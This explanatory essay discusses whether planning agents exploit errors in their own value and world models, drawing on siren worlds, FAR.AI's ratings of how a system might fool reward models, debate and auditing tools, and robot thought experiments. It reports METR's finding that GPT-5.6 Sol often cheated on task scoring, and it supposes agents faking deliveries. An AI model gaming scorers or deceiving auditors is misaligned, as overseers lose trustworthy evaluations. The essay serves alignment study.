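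A more relevant test for planners would limit the attacker to the robot's own actions and reward it for finding plans whose predicted score is far above their real score. If a strong attacker found no large gap, developers would have good evidence that the planner's search won't find one either. If the attacker did find a large gap, they would still have to check whether the overrated plan has a higher predicted score than the good plans. The mail robot's route through the glass panel does, but its route down the stairwell does only when the door is shut.

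## Would a capable agent search for its own model's errors?

The attackers in the last section looked for errors deliberately, while the planners discussed earlier found them only incidentally. A more capable agent could examine far more plans than CEM does and might reach errors that no present planner finds. But it might also know that long searches tend to return overrated plans (the optimizer's curse) and plan differently for that reason. People have debated which effect would be stronger since at least 2014, mostly through thought experiments.

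### Futures that only look good

In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014), Stuart Armstrong imagines people who ask an AI to design possible future worlds. They inspect each design, and the one they approve comes about. A secretly hostile AI can offer a "siren world", which looks irresistible on inspection but hides terrible suffering. The AI can hide a lot because a whole world is much more complicated than any inspection of it.

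The argument holds even without the hostile AI, because a search through all possible worlds will come across siren worlds if they are possible. Armstrong adds a second danger, "marketing worlds", in which nobody has hidden anything but everything serves to impress the inspectors. He compares a ruler whose subjects are independent and happy with one who controls human-like puppets down to their facial expressions. If both rulers know how an outsider will measure happiness, the one with the puppets can probably get the higher score. The inspection is in effect a reward model, and a siren world is an adversarial plan.

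The discussion of the essay gives a numerical example. Suppose one world in 10^100 is acceptable, one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world, and every siren or marketing world outranks every acceptable one. A search of 10^102 random worlds will contain about 100 acceptable worlds and has a one in 10^18 chance of containing a siren or marketing world. A search of 10^121 worlds will contain about ten of them, so it will choose one. There is therefore a range of search sizes large enough to find an acceptable world but small enough to be safe.

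A commenter, Lumifer, suggested taking the first acceptable world instead of the best of a fixed number, and Armstrong agreed this was better than his own proposal. With the numbers above, the first world to pass inspection has about a 1 in 10^20 chance of being a siren, however many worlds there are to search.

The rule also works in the earlier example with one bad plan in 10,000. A planner that stops at the first plan with a predicted score above 3 looks at about 59 plans on average, and the true value of its choice averages 1.69, compared with −5.32 when it picks the plan with the highest predicted score out of 10,000. But if the threshold is raised to 6, the planner chooses a bad plan nine times out of ten, because ordinary plans that score above 6 are rarer than bad plans.

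### Objections to siren worlds

The safe range depends on the real proportions of good and deceptive worlds, which nobody knows. One commenter also pointed out that nobody can search through whole universes. Armstrong replied that people might still ask an AI to simulate the consequences of a choice, glance at the result and approve it, which is enough for the problem to arise.

Another commenter doubted that marketing worlds are plausible, because the things people value tend to go together. A designer who asks for a fast, efficient and durable car will get an aerodynamic one without asking for it. Similarly, a society optimised for education, freedom and equality would probably have little crime. Armstrong answered that some worlds may do well on two measures, but the world that scores highest on one may still do badly on the other. Neth's example of happiness and beauty has the same structure.

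Another objection is that the most impressive acceptable world might be no worse than an acceptable world picked at random. As the section on statistics showed, this is true unless inspectors tend to overrate bad worlds more than good ones. The puppet example gives a reason to expect that they do, because total control over people makes their lives worse while making their world look better.

As a remedy, Armstrong suggested considering only realistic worlds, such as those that could follow from 25 yes-or-no decisions. That gives about 33 million worlds, probably too few to include a marketing world by chance. He also required that none of the decisions create an AI that itself optimises for passing the inspection. But a commenter argued that an AI whose goals are almost right could produce a world that looks like a siren world, and that people are more likely to build such an AI than a perfect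 one. Deceptive worlds would then be common among the realistic ones, and taking the first acceptable world would no longer be safe.

When asked later, Armstrong largely agreed that it would be enough to model one's uncertainty carefully and then optimise, though he thought some limit on optimisation might still be useful.

### Ability and incentive to exploit a helper

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) applies the worry to methods that developers use or have proposed, most of which use a helper model to train or check the main AI system. The paper comes from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit whose staff took part in the Go experiments. FAR.AI expects the helper models to have exploitable flaws. The table gives its ratings, which it calls subjective.

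| Method | Main system's ability to exploit the helper | Its incentive to do so | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate between AI systems | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation, then amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

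The incentive is high in the top two rows because training maximises the helper's score. Imitation only requires the system to match recorded behaviour, which gives it little incentive to fool anyone but also limits it to roughly human performance. In amplification, an imitation-trained model answers harder questions by sending sub-questions to copies of itself. It has an incentive to avoid sub-questions that would make a copy fail, but it can identify its own weaknesses well, and one bad answer could spread through the rest of the reasoning.

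An auditing tool gives no training signal, so the system has little direct reason to fool it. But if developers abandon training runs that the tool flags and keep the others, they select for systems that pass, which creates some pressure to fool the tool. A system that understood its situation and had long-term goals might also try to deceive it.

A system's ability to find errors in a helper model depends on its computing power and its access to the helper. It might know only roughly how the helper works, be able to query it, or have its weights. By these criteria, a planner that uses its own value model has ample access, and choosing plans by their score gives it an incentive to find errors. FAR.AI notes that the "adversary" may be as simple as the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in training.

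The researchers put the chance of solving the problem before AI transforms society at 20%, the chance of solving it afterwards at 45%, and the chance of never solving it at 35%. Their standard for a solution is low, since they would accept systems that an opponent can cheat out of some resources, as long as nobody can exploit them to cause a catastrophe. The percentages are guesses from 2023, and the table does not show whether an incentive in training becomes an aim of the trained agent.

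### Wanting an outcome or wanting its score

Critics of the siren-world picture accept that searching all plans for the one with the highest evaluation would be disastrous. But they attribute the problem to that design, which they think a capable agent need not have.

Suppose two mail robots have the same world model and the same value model, and differ only in what they use the value model for. Neither tampers with it. The first robot's goal is to get people their mail, and it uses the value model to judge which plans will do that. The second robot's goal is a high score from the value model. If some pattern of parcels on the floor causes the value model to give a record score by mistake, that pattern is just what the second robot is looking for. The first robot has no reason to look for the pattern, and if it came across one, it would have a reason to distrust the score.

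An agent that can think about its own planning can also choose how to plan. It can consider generating every possible plan and taking the one with the highest score. If it understands the optimizer's curse, it will predict that this method returns a plan whose score is far too high, with bad results for the things it cares about. So it will use another method, such as comparing a few plans built from approaches that worked before. People mostly do this. Someone choosing among three projects may pick the wrong one because of a bad mood, but the mistake is rarely fatal. The critics allow that such an agent can still make errors, and claim only that it doesn't search for them.

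They also consider it wasteful for one part of a system to search for plans that exploit the evaluator's errors, because another part then has to do as much work to prevent this, and neither effort helps with the system's actual task.

This reasoning is most convincing for errors in a world model. Hitting a glass panel would interfere with a robot's goal of delivering mail, so failing to model the panel is a mistake by the robot's own standards. The robot might also notice that staff walk 40 metres every day when a 10-metre route seems to be available. That should make it suspicious, and it could check by approaching the panel slowly and touching it. The reasoning is harder to apply to errors about value, because an agent may have no standard of its own by which they count as errors.

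### Whether planning finds the flaws anyway

Suppose the mail robot's value model has learned what a delivered parcel looks like, and gives the same score to an empty box on a desk. Empty boxes are easy to get, so the robot could cover every desk with them. Would the robot choose to do that?

Some people expect a capable agent to search for its own model's errors because many agents take whichever action their value model scores highest. If empty boxes score well and a search can reach them, the agent will eventually choose them, even without inspecting its value model or wishing anyone harm.

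Their opponents reply that nothing directs the agent towards empty boxes. In training, it earned reward for real deliveries, so it learned to think about addresses, corridors and sorting. Producing fake parcels takes steps that training never reinforced. The agent gives its planner concrete goals, such as reaching the laboratory, rather than the goal of maximising the value model's output. The value model helped shape the agent's habits, but this doesn't mean the agent aims for a high value.

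Both sides agree that if an agent weighs every possible future by its value, its value model has to be robust to that search. They disagree about how much a useful agent would resemble such an agent.

A capable agent is useful because it can think of things it has never done. An agent that can plan a printing business can also think of printing counterfeit money, and if it compares the two by their predicted value, it may choose counterfeiting. Forbidding some lines of thought may only delay the discovery of flawed plans. If restrictions removed 995 of every 1,000 flawed plans, a random search would take about 200 times as long to find one. Restrictions strong enough to remove all the flawed plans might also remove most good new ones.

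The defenders answer that the source of the candidates matters more than their number. Suppose a program that generates realistic faces produces 10,000 images, and a classifier with known flaws picks the one it scores as most face-like. The winner will very probably still be a face. Picking the best of N images makes no image more than N times as likely to appear than in a single draw, so if the program produces a misleading image once in a billion tries, such an image wins at most once in 100,000 searches. An agent that proposes plans like those that have worked before should have similar protection.

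Experiments with language models have tested roughly this set-up, since every candidate answer comes from a model that already writes plausible text. Very large searches made answers worse with some reward models but not with others (see the section on reward models). A good source of candidates therefore seems to allow much more search before the reward model's errors make answers worse, but it doesn't always prevent this.

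### A flaw to the designer, a good idea to the agent

Reflection helps only if the agent regards the flaw as a flaw. Someone who values saving lives may conclude that copying people's minds into a computer would save them. If evolution counts as the designer of human concern for others, this is an error because the copies have no genes, but the person sees it as a thoughtful extension of what they already care about. A mail robot might likewise see nothing wrong with empty boxes, and thinking longer about its values could make it more confident that they count.

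People also mislead themselves in ways they would not endorse. They fall for scams, join cults and find high-minded reasons for buying what they already wanted. The defenders reply that many of these cases are more like outside attacks, because another person profits from the deception. That is true of scams, but some people reach harmful beliefs while honestly trying to answer hard questions. An AI system that did as much thinking as a whole society might encounter such ideas as often as a society does.

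An agent that cares about outcomes doesn't search for flattering errors in its own model, but its designers still have to give it the right outcome to care about. Training might produce a robot that cares about emptying its trolley quickly instead of delivering the mail. It would plan well and never fool itself, but it would leave the parcels in a cupboard because that empties the trolley faster. Some researchers think that an agent that cares about outcomes still has fewer ways to fail. Others think this approach gains little, because designers would need the same tools to check an agent's values as to check an evaluator.

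Developers also can't easily do without search. Comparing only three plans doesn't by itself make a planner safe, because something had to choose those three from an enormous number of possibilities. If they are good plans, that earlier step was already a strong selection, and the planner's safety also depends on what it selected for.

### Evidence from current systems

The planners in the earlier experiments could not examine their own methods. Their failures confirm that search can select for errors even when the planner isn't trying to find them, but they are weak evidence about an agent that could decide to stop. On Wall, an agent could have stopped early knowing only that long searches are risky, not where its model was wrong. Stopping early would have helped less than half as much as correcting the labels did.

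Planners that start from a trained policy's suggestions are closer to what the defenders describe. Dream-MPC, which hardly searches beyond the policy's suggestions, showed little sign of exploiting its model's errors. Pham and Bera's planner did somewhat worse when it refined the suggestions for longer, though the drop may be partly due to chance. A sensible starting point may not help much if the search can move far from it.

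Language-model agents are more relevant because they can reason about their own methods. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and estimated its time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. METR's estimate was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated.

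A more than twentyfold difference suggests that cheating was common on the long tasks. This cheating is only indirect evidence about planning, because the flaw was in how the tasks were scored, not in the model's own predictions. Unlike an adversarial plan, a successful cheat works as the agent expects. It requires accurate predictions about the scorer, so an agent could be good at cheating and also careful to keep its own beliefs correct.

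The finding bears more directly on what agents care about. An agent that understood the intended outcome and wanted only that would have no reason to cheat, so the finding counts against assuming that training reliably produces agents that care about outcomes. It doesn't establish that GPT-5.6 Sol was aiming at the score itself, since training may have rewarded particular shortcuts that it then repeated out of habit.

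### Observations that would favour each side

A direct test would let an agent control its own planning. Researchers could put two flaws into its models: a false shortcut in the world model and a false prize, like the empty boxes, in the reward model. The agent would choose how many plans to compare and when to stop. If a plan looked surprisingly good, the agent could also test it in a real trial or ask a person about it. None of the experiments described so far gave an agent these choices.

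The researchers would then repeat the test with more capable agents. If these agents chose overrated plans more often, even though they were free to stop early or check, that would support the view that planning ability itself creates the danger. The evidence would be even stronger if they kept doing so after being warned that the models contained errors. The opposite view would gain support if more capable agents stopped sooner, used their trials to test plans with suspiciously high scores and failed less often, without any penalty built in by the developers.

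Researchers should score the two flaws separately. An agent has its own reasons to avoid the false short cut, so avoiding it would not show that the agent would also turn down the false prize. For the prize, researchers would need to compare agents that could tell what their designers wanted with agents that could not. An agent that took the prize without knowing what the designers wanted would have failed to learn the right goal. If it took the prize while correctly predicting that they would object, then it wasn't aiming at what they wanted, and a more accurate world model would not fix that.
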